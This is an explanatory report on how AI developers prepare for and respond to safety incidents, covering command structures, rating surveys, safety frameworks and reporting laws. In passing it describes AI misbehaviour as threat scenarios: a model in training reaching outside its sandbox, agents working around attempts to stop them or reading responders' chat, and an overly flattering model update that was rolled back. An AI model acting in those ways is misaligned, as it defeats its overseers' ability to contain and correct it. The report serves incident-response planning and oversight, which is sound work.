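# Organisational factors in AI developers' readiness for safety incidents

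## What readiness means and how organisations differ in it

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside the limits its developer set. Organisational readiness is what an AI developer has in place to deal with such events. Some developers will handle them better than others, and three features of an organisation are often given as reasons: how far one person or unit directs the response, how much of the procedure is written down, and how big the organisation is. Ownership, sources of income and competitive pressure may matter as much. There is little direct evidence on AI developers, so much of what is said about their readiness is based on fire services, software companies, chemical plants and other organisations with longer experience of handling incidents.

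### From alert to review

An on-call engineer at an AI company might get an alert from a monitoring tool at 2:40 in the morning. A model in training has been practising software tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no internet access, but the log now shows connections to an outside address. The run is using several thousand chips, and stopping it would waste days of expensive work. The engineer knows the command to stop it, but it is less clear whether she has the authority to use it. Her manager is asleep, the training team needs the run to finish before a launch, and the last three similar alerts were logging errors.

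The alert is detection. The engineer's next job is triage. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a preliminary review to establish whether an incident has really occurred, how severe it is and how urgent it is. The document is the current incident guide from NIST, the US standards institute. It distinguishes escalation, which generally means adding resources, from elevation, which means bringing in higher management. The engineer probably needs both, though people usually call either one "escalation".

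Containment means keeping the incident from spreading, here by cutting the network connection or pausing the run. Notification means formally telling customers, partners, regulators or anyone else affected. Deadlines can be short. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice gives two days for the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Recovery then returns the system to normal operation, and review means looking for the cause and changing whatever allowed the incident to happen.

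Real incidents do not follow this order. NIST's earlier guide drew the phases as a circle, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues dropped that model because recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the lessons should not wait that long. Responders may also have to contain an incident before they understand its cause. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of recommendations from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Every system should therefore have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, covering what to do with it while the cause is investigated.

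There is also a case for waiting, because the engineer may learn what the model is trying to reach if she lets the run continue under close watch. Nelson and colleagues recognise the same trade-off with human intruders, but add that deliberate delay is dangerous because the intruder may get further into the system.

### Readiness and response performance

Readiness is the people, authority, plans, tools and practice an organisation has before an incident. Response performance is how quickly and how well it detects, contains, reports and learns from an actual one. An outsider can judge readiness from documents, interviews and inspections. Judging performance requires timestamps for when the first sign appeared, when somebody noticed it, when the harmful activity ended and when the affected people heard about it. Drills fall somewhere in between because they show people acting, but in a staged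 event.

The vocabulary varies between fields. In UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' disaster terminology, "preparedness" covers knowledge and capacities, while "readiness" is the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when required. That ability is hard to observe until something tests it, so most assessments count what is in place instead. Sources also differ on whether preparing is part of responding. Nelson and colleagues put it outside the response, whereas China's Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, makes prevention and preparedness the first of four phases. The difference is partly one of classification, but it affects measurement, because a score that mixes the two gives a developer credit for its response before anything has happened.

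A case from outside AI shows how much the two can differ. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts an accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. Shortly before five in the morning, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and was trapped in its steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. The escalator had a stop button, marked as the law requires. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed it. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

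An inspector looking for a stop button would have found one, but a better inspector would also have asked who watches the station at that hour and whether passengers know what the button is for. Outside assessments of AI developers have the same weakness, since a published policy is much easier to inspect than the habit of acting on it. A developer can also be readier than an assessment would show. A small team with no written plan, for example, may contain an incident in minutes because the person who built the system happens to be awake.

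Perez argues from such cases that stopping a system is an institutional practice, and that the button is only one part of it. Someone must also have the authority to press it, know what evidence justifies pressing it, and be a person whose knowledge counts. The engineer at 2:40 has the button, but she is unsure whether she has the authority to use it, how much evidence she needs, and whether her reading of the log outweighs the training team's.

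Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept were coded as having no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools). The sample consists of incidents that did harm, so it probably omits quick stops that prevented harm, and the 80 per cent is a poor measure of how often developers fail. The more useful result is that some incidents lacked authority and others lacked technical means, which suggests that developers need both.

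### What a developer can do

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of the actions a developer can take if its model turns out to be dangerous after release. They sorted these actions into five groups and expected developers to combine them.

| Action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups; keep access only for an approved list |
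| Limit frequency of use | Cap prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications |
| Restrict functions | Filter outputs; stop customers from retraining the model; limit how far it can act on its own |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model; cut power to its servers; delete it; bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

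The list has since grown to include more measures that act on the developer's own systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes isolating the servers that answer requests, freezing fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a finished model), and rollback (replacing a deployed model with an earlier version known to be safe). O'Brien and colleagues had already mentioned reverting to a previous model in 2023, but they were writing about models in use, and the engineer's problem is a model still in training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop procedures for pausing training when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability.

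A developer that lacks precise ways to restrict a model has to use broader ones. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have even less control because anyone can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues call most of their restrictions unenforceable in that case.

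Some of these actions can be triggered automatically, without a human decision. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes that this should depend on the cause of the incident. Accidental failures call for circuit-breakers, which halt the system automatically and reset quickly, as in stock markets. A system that works against its operators calls for a series of deliberate, authorised steps, because it can adapt to a fixed defence. The distinction is sensible, but responders would need to know early which kind of event they face, and Gruetzemacher excludes detection and verification from the framework. The framework also concerns catastrophes, so applying it to a single suspicious training run goes beyond its scope.

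Whatever the action, someone needs what Gekker and colleagues call clearly defined authority to take disruptive steps. Organisation researchers have long tried to measure where an organisation places that authority and whether it does so in writing.

### Centralisation, formalisation and size

Centralisation is the degree to which people at the top of an organisation take the decisions, rather than people further down. Formalisation is the degree to which roles and procedures are written down and bind the staff. In *Dimensions of Organization Structure* (1968), Pugh, Hickson and colleagues scored organisations on a set of scales and looked for underlying patterns. They found that concentration of authority was a separate dimension from the structuring of activities, which includes written rules, and concluded that the idea of a single bureaucratic type was no longer useful. A company can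 therefore have extensive written rules that let the night shift stop anything, or a founder who decides everything and writes nothing down.

Measures of centralisation and formalisation are often crude. *Which factors play a role in Dutch health promotion professionals' decision*, a survey about recruiting schools to a smoking-prevention programme, measured each with a single question. The one for centralisation was whether the respondent's superior involves subordinates in the decision, and the one for formalisation was whether the respondent follows standards or protocols. These questions cover ordinary work, but centralised command, in which one person or unit holds the authority to direct the response, may exist only during an emergency, as in the incident command systems that fire services use. A developer whose research teams choose their own projects could still have a single commander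 during an incident, and a survey of its daily habits would miss that.

Decision rights, the stated authority to take a given step, matter more directly in an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that leaders may reserve the largest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service. Such a policy is both formal and centralised. It would be just as formal but much less centralised if it gave the same power to the engineer on call.

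Size usually means headcount or revenue. These can rank AI developers differently, because a fairly small staff can run a product with very large sales. Neither measures how many people could drop their work to respond to an incident in the middle of the night. That depends on slack, meaning the staff, money and time an organisation does not need for daily work, and a large company may have little of it. Large organisations can also be harder to coordinate because they may have several response teams, each responsible for one part of the business. Nelson and colleagues advise joining these teams in a single coordinated body so that training and information do not diverge.

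### Commercial structure

Commercial structure covers who owns a developer, how it earns and raises money, whom its board answers to and what competition it faces. It affects readiness because almost every action in the table has some commercial downside. A shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model and drive those customers to a rival, and O'Brien and colleagues feared that cautious companies would fall behind less cautious ones. They pointed to two early withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone depended on either. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once many businesses relied on it.

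This argument rests on incentives, which could be reversed for some companies. A developer that sells to hospitals or banks may lose more from a badly handled incident than from a day's outage.

### Predicting and causing

If developers with longer incident plans contained incidents faster, plan length would predict performance, but writing a longer plan would not necessarily make a developer faster. Richer companies may have both longer plans and more engineers on call, which would make wealth a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Companies often write plans after a bad incident, so those with the best plans may also have the worst histories. A developer with good monitoring can also appear less safe than one that is not looking for incidents, because it finds and reports more of them.

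An insurer, or a regulator choosing which developer to inspect first, can use any factor that reliably predicts readiness, even if it doesn't cause it. But someone deciding what the law should require, or whether to appoint an incident commander, needs to know what effect the change would have.

### Which other organisations are comparable

Few AI incidents are on record, so most of the evidence has to come from other kinds of organisation, some of which resemble AI developers more than others. The closest ones face severe events that are too rare for staff to learn mainly by repetition. Their technology is complex enough that the people on duty may not understand a failure as it happens. They have minutes or hours to act, and stopping operations costs them money.

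Emergency services deal with severe events under time pressure, but they do so every week and don't lose sales as a result. Businesses hit by floods or earthquakes face rare disasters and commercial losses, but they can't switch off the hazard. Software operations teams, who keep online services running, are probably the closest to AI developers in technology and commercial stakes, but their outages are frequent and mostly mild. Cybersecurity teams are similar in many of these ways and also face an opponent. Hazardous industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and railways seem to fit all four features best, but their equipment changes far more slowly than AI models do.

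None of them fits completely. *AIR* (2026), a proposal for incident response in AI agents, lists three obstacles to borrowing the traditional methods: whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on intent and context; agents keep producing new plans, which can fail in new ways; and the side effects of their actions build up across tools, which complicates containment and recovery. Cybersecurity is also a limited model because its guides mostly assume an attacker. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, in which 95 per cent involved no attacker. However, those incidents predate today's agents, and a capable agent may act to get around an attempt to stop it. Cybersecurity teams are the only comparison group that regularly faces something that adapts to its countermeasures, but they have mostly learned to expect a person behind it.

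## What AI developers have in place and how outsiders rate it

Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' preparations for incidents comes from the developers themselves. A few have answered a questionnaire, and about a dozen have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies and manages severe risks. Several groups have used this material to score the developers, and lawmakers have begun to demand more of it. Nearly all of the material concerns readiness, with little on how fast anyone detected or contained a real incident.

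### The survey question on emergencies

The most specific evidence is one question from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it grades leading AI companies on safety, partly on the basis of a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, both print the companies' answers. Each time the institute asked which parts of an emergency response capability the company had implemented, and offered five to tick:

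- an ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past 12 months that included models in internal use
- an ability to tighten safeguards or restrict particular capabilities, such as web browsing, quickly and worldwide, with the same kind of test
- at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months
- a formal written plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold that triggers the emergency response, a named incident commander and a duty roster that runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week
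- a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant government agencies for a specific kind of risk, such as biological or cyber

A company could also choose "none of the above" or write an answer of its own.

| Company | December 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Ticked all five | Ticked all five |
| OpenAI | Ticked none; wrote its own answer | Ticked none; wrote almost the same answer |
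| Anthropic | Ticked none; referred to its Responsible Scaling Policy and transparency pages | Ticked none; referred to the same documents and its Frontier Compliance Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question |
| xAI | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question | Did not return the survey |

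DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud returned neither survey. Mistral, which the institute added in July, did not return that one.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, was the only company to claim a live drill or a named incident commander. It attached no test results, drill dates or plan. In July it reported that it had not yet published a safety framework, so outsiders have no document to check its claims against.

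OpenAI's answer covers part of the list. The company wrote that it can roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use, but it gave no 12-hour limit and did not mention tests on internal models. It described formal plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, which nearly meets the item on written plans, but it did not confirm a single named commander or a round-the-clock roster. It did not mention drills or 24-hour contacts with government.

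OpenAI was the only company to name a real rollback. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o too flattering. Its December answer placed this "within the last year". Its July answer said "last year", and by then the rollback was too old to meet the 12-month condition. An actual rollback is still better evidence than a ticked box. The July answers also predate the Hugging Face intrusion, after which OpenAI changed its plan.

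The empty cells are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind and Meta both answered other questions in July, including one on how far they had implemented their safety frameworks (Google DeepMind said fully, and Meta said substantially). A blank does not mean "no", because the companies could have chosen "none of the above". They may regard the details as confidential, or their lawyers may have advised against answering.

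Some of the trouble comes from how the institute worded the question. The item on written plans combines four things, so a company with a plan, a trigger and a commander but no night roster could not honestly tick it, and would look the same as a company with none of them. The two technical items also combine two things each, having an ability and having tested it recently. The question also leaves out most of what the engineer at 2:40 in the morning needed to know, such as who may stop a training run and on what evidence.

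### What the index grades measure

The institute's overall grades cover much more than incidents. For the July edition, seven AI researchers and governance experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and graded each company in each area. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

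Only two of the 37 indicators are explicitly about incidents. One, added in July, covers how companies handled major harms linked to their systems, and the other covers whether they report serious incidents to governments. Most of the rest cover topics such as dangerous-capability tests, watermarks, user privacy and military contracts. Z.ai could therefore tick every emergency item and still get a D−, while Anthropic ticked none and ranked first. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for incident response, but marked it down for publishing neither a framework nor a clear governance structure.

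The recommendations to individual companies are more useful here than the grades because several concern who has the authority to make decisions. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It found no procedure at xAI for linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about deployment.

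These criticisms concern how companies decide whether to launch a model, where the worry is that an executive with a product to sell will overrule the safety staff. During an incident, the worry is instead that too many people have to agree before anyone can act. OpenAI's leaders can override their advisers, which counts against the company in a governance rating but might help it stop a model quickly. A rating of authority over launches therefore can't simply be used as a rating of authority during an incident.

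### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines only the published frameworks. The study comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and covers the twelve companies that had published a framework following the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates.

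The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores was on a scale from 0 per cent (the framework does not mention the matter) to 100 per cent (it meets the highest standard). Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance and another for the other three areas, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

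Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent and the lowest score, Cohere's, was 8. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 51 per cent. The gap between that hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, where the scores were 75 and 20 per cent. Some developers therefore have practices, at least on paper, that the typical developer has not committed to.

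| Governance criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Protocol for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model | Most companies scored 50% or more; xAI and Cohere scored 10% |
| Named owner for each key risk | Microsoft scored 75%; most scored 25% or less |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42 scored 90%; nobody else scored above 25% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic scored 75%; nobody else scored above 25% |
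| Internal audit | Microsoft scored highest; seven of the twelve scored 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver scored 90%; nobody else scored above 25% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | Nvidia scored 75%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less |

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The study's text and its detailed score sheet don't always match. For example, one gives Anthropic's escalation procedures 50 per cent and the other gives them 75. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third overall, to write its framework.

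The top-ranked frameworks are fairly clear about who has final authority. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the safety policy, decide together. Anthropic sends their decisions to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. Other industries usually separate these roles so that commercial pressure on the decision-maker does not reach the person checking the decision.

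Internal audit has a similar purpose. An auditor who doesn't report to the people running the safety programme can check whether they do what the framework promises. Even Microsoft's score is based on a statement that the company's general internal audit covers its framework, and that audit may only check whether staff followed procedure. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to procedural compliance. Such a review could confirm that an incident plan exists and that staff signed it, without showing whether the plan would work.

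Most companies have written down how they decide on a launch, but many have written little about what they do when something goes wrong. A launch decision takes days or weeks, and senior staff have reports to read. During an incident, the night shift may have only a few minutes to act, and a rule that sends every decision to the chief executive is little help if staff cannot reach that person.

The overall scores hardly reflect this difference. Escalation procedures make up a quarter of the score for decision-making, which makes up a quarter of the score for governance, which is a quarter of the total. A framework that doesn't mention escalation would therefore lose at most about 1.6 points out of 100. A few other criteria, such as monitoring after release, also matter in an incident, but the total is still a poor guide to which developer would respond best. The scores on individual criteria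 are more useful for that.

### What the frameworks promise in an incident

Some companies have made specific promises. In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to a model. Nvidia promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans and described teams with the authority to intervene, but did not specify their roles. xAI described its response in more detail than most companies, but kept discretion over every step.

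Developers' promises more commonly concern models that are not yet in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, lists nine policies with conditions for halting a planned deployment. Such a condition is a kind of escalation trigger, since it obliges the company to act when a test result crosses a line. But because it applies before release, a company can meet it by delaying the release, without keeping staff on call.

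Frameworks also change often. Two companies revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it wrote only that it may do so. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils involved in safety decisions, and the next version replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well have continued as before, but the older text would have been more useful to staff looking for the right person to alert. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1.

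In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges, and some had made them depend on what competitors do. Companies can still pause a training run in an emergency, but a worried employee no longer has that rule to cite when asking for a pause. This may matter when the employee is junior and the run is expensive.

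According to the business publication Inc. Russia, Guidelight AI Standards, a group that promotes safe development practices, graded five large developers and found that most had published no plan for containing a model that tries to evade human control. The group rated OpenAI best and Anthropic and Meta worst. The companies' replies suggest that some may have unpublished measures. An OpenAI spokesperson described a procedure for restricting access rights, suspending workloads and shutting a model down completely, and said the company had already used it. Google said the assessment did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

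### What the rules require

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. Stelling and colleagues add that the framework must also cover models in internal use, where an incident during development would happen. The law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. It also sets the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life.

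New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline, but it does not take effect until January 2027, according to Inc. Russia. Members of Congress from both parties have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to build and maintain a technical way to shut down their models in an emergency.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They must also check outside sources, such as press reports and incident databases, for serious incidents, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by an update every four weeks until the company resolves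 the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action, and the company must keep the records for at least five years. In December 2025 the institute was still urging Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to sign.

China's reporting duties are older and mainly concern content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to promptly remove unlawful material, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. Separate provisions on synthetic media require providers to keep records and make a timely report to the internet regulator. The Future of Life Institute points out that the generative AI rules were not written for catastrophic incidents. They still mean that Chinese developers already need a way to send urgent reports to a government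 office, which may partly explain why Z.ai could tick the item on government contacts. At the same date, the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

The newest American commitments are voluntary. After a roundtable with President Trump in late September 2026, six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external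 auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). In early December it was too soon to tell how much the auditors would be allowed to see.

Reporting deadlines of this kind generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models closely will face more of them than one that does little monitoring. Some of the rules also cover only developers above a certain size, which complicates comparisons between large and small companies.

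### What answers and documents can show

A company's practice can fall short of its framework or go beyond it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. They also accept that a company may do more than it publishes. This seems quite likely for incident response at companies such as Microsoft and Google, which may handle AI incidents through general security procedures that their AI frameworks don't mention.

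Companies also have legal reasons to be vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, says that a company that publishes very specific commitments and then fails to meet them could face lawsuits for unfair advertising. SB 53 may strengthen this incentive, because a company can more easily avoid a fine for breaking its own framework if it commits to little. Stelling and colleagues would reply that accountability is the purpose of a framework, and that a company willing to be held to its commitments should accept some legal risk. Both points seem right to me as a matter of incentives, so a shorter or vaguer framework next year would not be good evidence of weaker preparation.

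On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as the leaders in capability. These top scorers may have better practices, but they may also find it easier to promise things that they don't expect to have to do soon.

Answers that make a company look bad deserve more trust than answers that flatter it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities when safety tests put a model above the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they would not release it. OpenAI and xAI both answered that they had no such policy, though neither had anything to gain from saying so. Z.ai reported a duty to notify a regulator, and Anthropic pointed to its commitment to tell the US government when a model needs stronger safeguards. Z.ai's ticks on emergency response deserve less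 trust. They may all be accurate, but a company that had done only half of the things listed would still have had some temptation to tick them all.

Self-reports would be easier to check if they included more detail. A developer could publish the date of its last drill, how long it took to roll back a model, and the job title of the person who ordered the rollback. An auditor could then compare these with system logs and staff rosters.

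### Comparing five companies

Even with good measurements, a comparison of only five developers could show a match by chance between how centralised their command was and how quickly they contained comparable incidents.

If centralisation were unrelated to response speed, all 120 possible orderings of the five companies (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) would be equally likely. A two-sided test counts both the perfect match and its exact reverse, because centralised command might make a response faster or slower. The probability of a result this extreme by chance, the p-value, is therefore 2/120, or about 0.017, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

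If two neighbouring companies swap places, the rankings no longer match perfectly. There are four such swaps, so five orderings, including the perfect match, are at least this close to a perfect match, and another five are at least this close to a perfect reversal. The p-value is therefore 10/120, or about 0.083, which is too high to be significant. Agreement between rankings is usually measured with Spearman's correlation, which for five companies without ties is 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks. One swap gives 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, which would be very high in most research but is not statistically significant with only five companies.

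SaferAI's scores rank the five leading Western developers in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The institute's July index differs only in placing Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20 per cent. The agreement between the two ratings has a p-value of 0.083, but two more points for Google DeepMind would have made the orders identical and lowered the p-value to 0.017. A conclusion that depends on two points in a subjective score is not worth much, and the two groups also read many of the same documents.

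With fewer companies, even a perfect match can't pass the test. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. Only three companies gave any answer to the institute's emergency question in July, so the lowest possible p-value there is 2/6, or 0.33.

Testing several explanations makes a lucky match more likely. Each one has a 1 in 60 chance of a perfect match or a perfect reversal. Someone who tested centralisation, formalisation, size, ownership, revenue and competition would have a chance of 1 − (59/60)⁶, or nearly 10 per cent, of getting at least one false "significant" result. This assumes that the six are unrelated, but larger companies also tend to have more revenue, so a perfect match with size might really be a match with revenue.

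A sample of twelve companies, as in SaferAI's study, would be a real improvement, because a correlation of about 0.59 would then be statistically significant. A ranking by response time is still missing, since only a few developers have disclosed incidents in enough detail to time their response. More incidents from the same developers would help less than one might expect. Ten incidents at OpenAI would provide a good deal of information about OpenAI, but would still count as one company in a comparison of ownership or size.

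With five companies, such a test can detect only a nearly perfect relationship, so organisation may make a difference even if the test finds none. A close account of a single incident may be more informative, since it can show whether responders lost time looking for the cause or waiting for someone with the authority to act.

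## Centralised command

An engineer who has to wait for permission to stop a training run loses time, even with good monitoring. A company can avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance who will be in charge. American fire services have done this for decades with the Incident Command System, a standard way of setting up a temporary organisation to handle one emergency. Software companies have copied parts of it.

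### How the Incident Command System works

Firefighters in Southern California developed the Incident Command System after the destructive wildfires of the 1970s. *An Analysis of the Incident Command System* (Chang, 2015) reports that crews from different agencies lacked common terms, had no agreed way of setting priorities, and were short of radio links, maps and weather forecasts. Planners at first concentrated on higher-level coordination between agencies and, according to the encyclopedia article *Incident Command System*, saw the need for a structure at the fire itself only in 1972. The federal government later made the system a condition of preparedness funding for states and localities, so police forces and many other agencies now use it too.

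The first qualified responder to arrive takes command, even if fairly junior, and keeps it until a formal handover. Under "single command", the simplest version, this person is responsible for identifying and achieving all the strategic goals of the response (Moore, 2006, *Managing Disaster*). The commander works out what is happening, sets objectives and requests the people and equipment needed to meet them.

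In a small incident, the commander may do everything. As the incident grows, the commander hands over functions one at a time and keeps the rest. The table lists the main roles, with an invented example of what each might do at an AI developer.

| Role | At a wildfire | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets objectives and assigns the other roles | Decides that cutting off the model comes before finding the cause |
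| Operations | Directs the crews fighting the fire | Pauses the run, revokes passwords, restricts tools |
| Planning | Tracks the fire and prepares the next shift's plan | Keeps the timeline and works out what the model could reach next |
| Logistics | Finds engines, food and fuel | Finds spare computers, specialists and a secure way to talk |
| Finance and administration | Records costs and contracts | Records costs and checks customer contracts |
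| Public information and liaison | Deals with the press and other agencies | Deals with customers, regulators and affected companies |

The system also limits how many people report to one supervisor, usually to between three and seven, with five as the rule of thumb. Each person has only one supervisor. A supervisor with too many people splits the group and appoints someone to lead each part. With five people under each supervisor, a commander can direct 155 people (5 + 25 + 125) through three levels while speaking directly to only five.

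Roles can also be temporary. *Application of Incident Command Structure to clinical trial management* describes how medical researchers used the system to run drug trials. A few people handle the most important work at the start, and the team adds units as the trial grows. When a role is no longer needed, its holder moves to another.

When command passes to someone else, the outgoing commander briefs the successor on what has happened, the objectives and who is doing what. Everyone then learns who is in charge and from what time. A senior officer who arrives later can take command this way or leave the junior commander in place and advise them.

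When several organisations have legal responsibility for the same emergency and none can give orders to the others, they can form a unified command. Their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, which a single operations chief carries out. Each organisation keeps authority over its own staff, so unified command depends on the commanders reaching agreement.

Under such a system, the engineer at 2:40 a.m. would be the first incident commander. She could pause the run and call in a security specialist without first having to establish her seniority over the training team, and she could hand over command when someone better qualified joined the call.

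### The version software companies use

Google calls its version Incident Management at Google. Its published guidance for reliability engineers, who keep its services running, retains the incident commander, who still holds every role not yet delegated. An operations lead works on the fault, and only the operations team should change the system during the incident. A communications lead sends updates. Someone may also take on planning, which includes arranging handovers and recording temporary changes that engineers must later undo.

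Restricting who may change the system guards against uncoordinated changes, which are particularly harmful in software. A firefighter who ignores the plan can usually affect only one part of the fire, but an engineer with the right permissions can change a service worldwide. If two people try different fixes at once, neither can tell which one worked, or whether one of them caused a new fault.

Google also replaced the command post with a chat channel or call and a shared document that responders update as they work. At a handover, the outgoing commander explicitly names a successor and stays until the successor accepts. The public guide from PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, goes further by making the commander the highest-ranking person on the call, whatever their ordinary job. An executive who starts giving instructions should expect to be asked whether they want to take command.

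Practitioners based all this advice on their experience of outages and did not compare teams with and without commanders. The advice also assumes that the faulty system will not react to the response. An AI agent with access to a company's internal tools might be able to read the chat channel where responders are planning to stop it, so a developer would want responders to use a channel that its models cannot reach.

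### Why responders might need one commander

Without a commander, competent people can undo each other's work. Suppose the security team cuts a training run's network connection. The infrastructure team sees a broken job and restarts it on a different group of machines. Both teams have followed their normal procedures, but the model is connected again. A commander who knew what both teams were doing could have prevented this.

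A commander can also combine reports that look minor on their own. One team may notice odd network traffic, another may get a complaint from a website's owner, and a third may see an unexpected computing bill. Any one of these reports might reasonably wait until morning, but the three together would justify stopping the run at once.

Centralised command can also let one person take an expensive step without waiting for approval, but only if the role carries that authority. A commander who can convene a meeting but cannot pause a training run or withdraw a product is in effect a coordinator, and still needs an executive to approve those steps.

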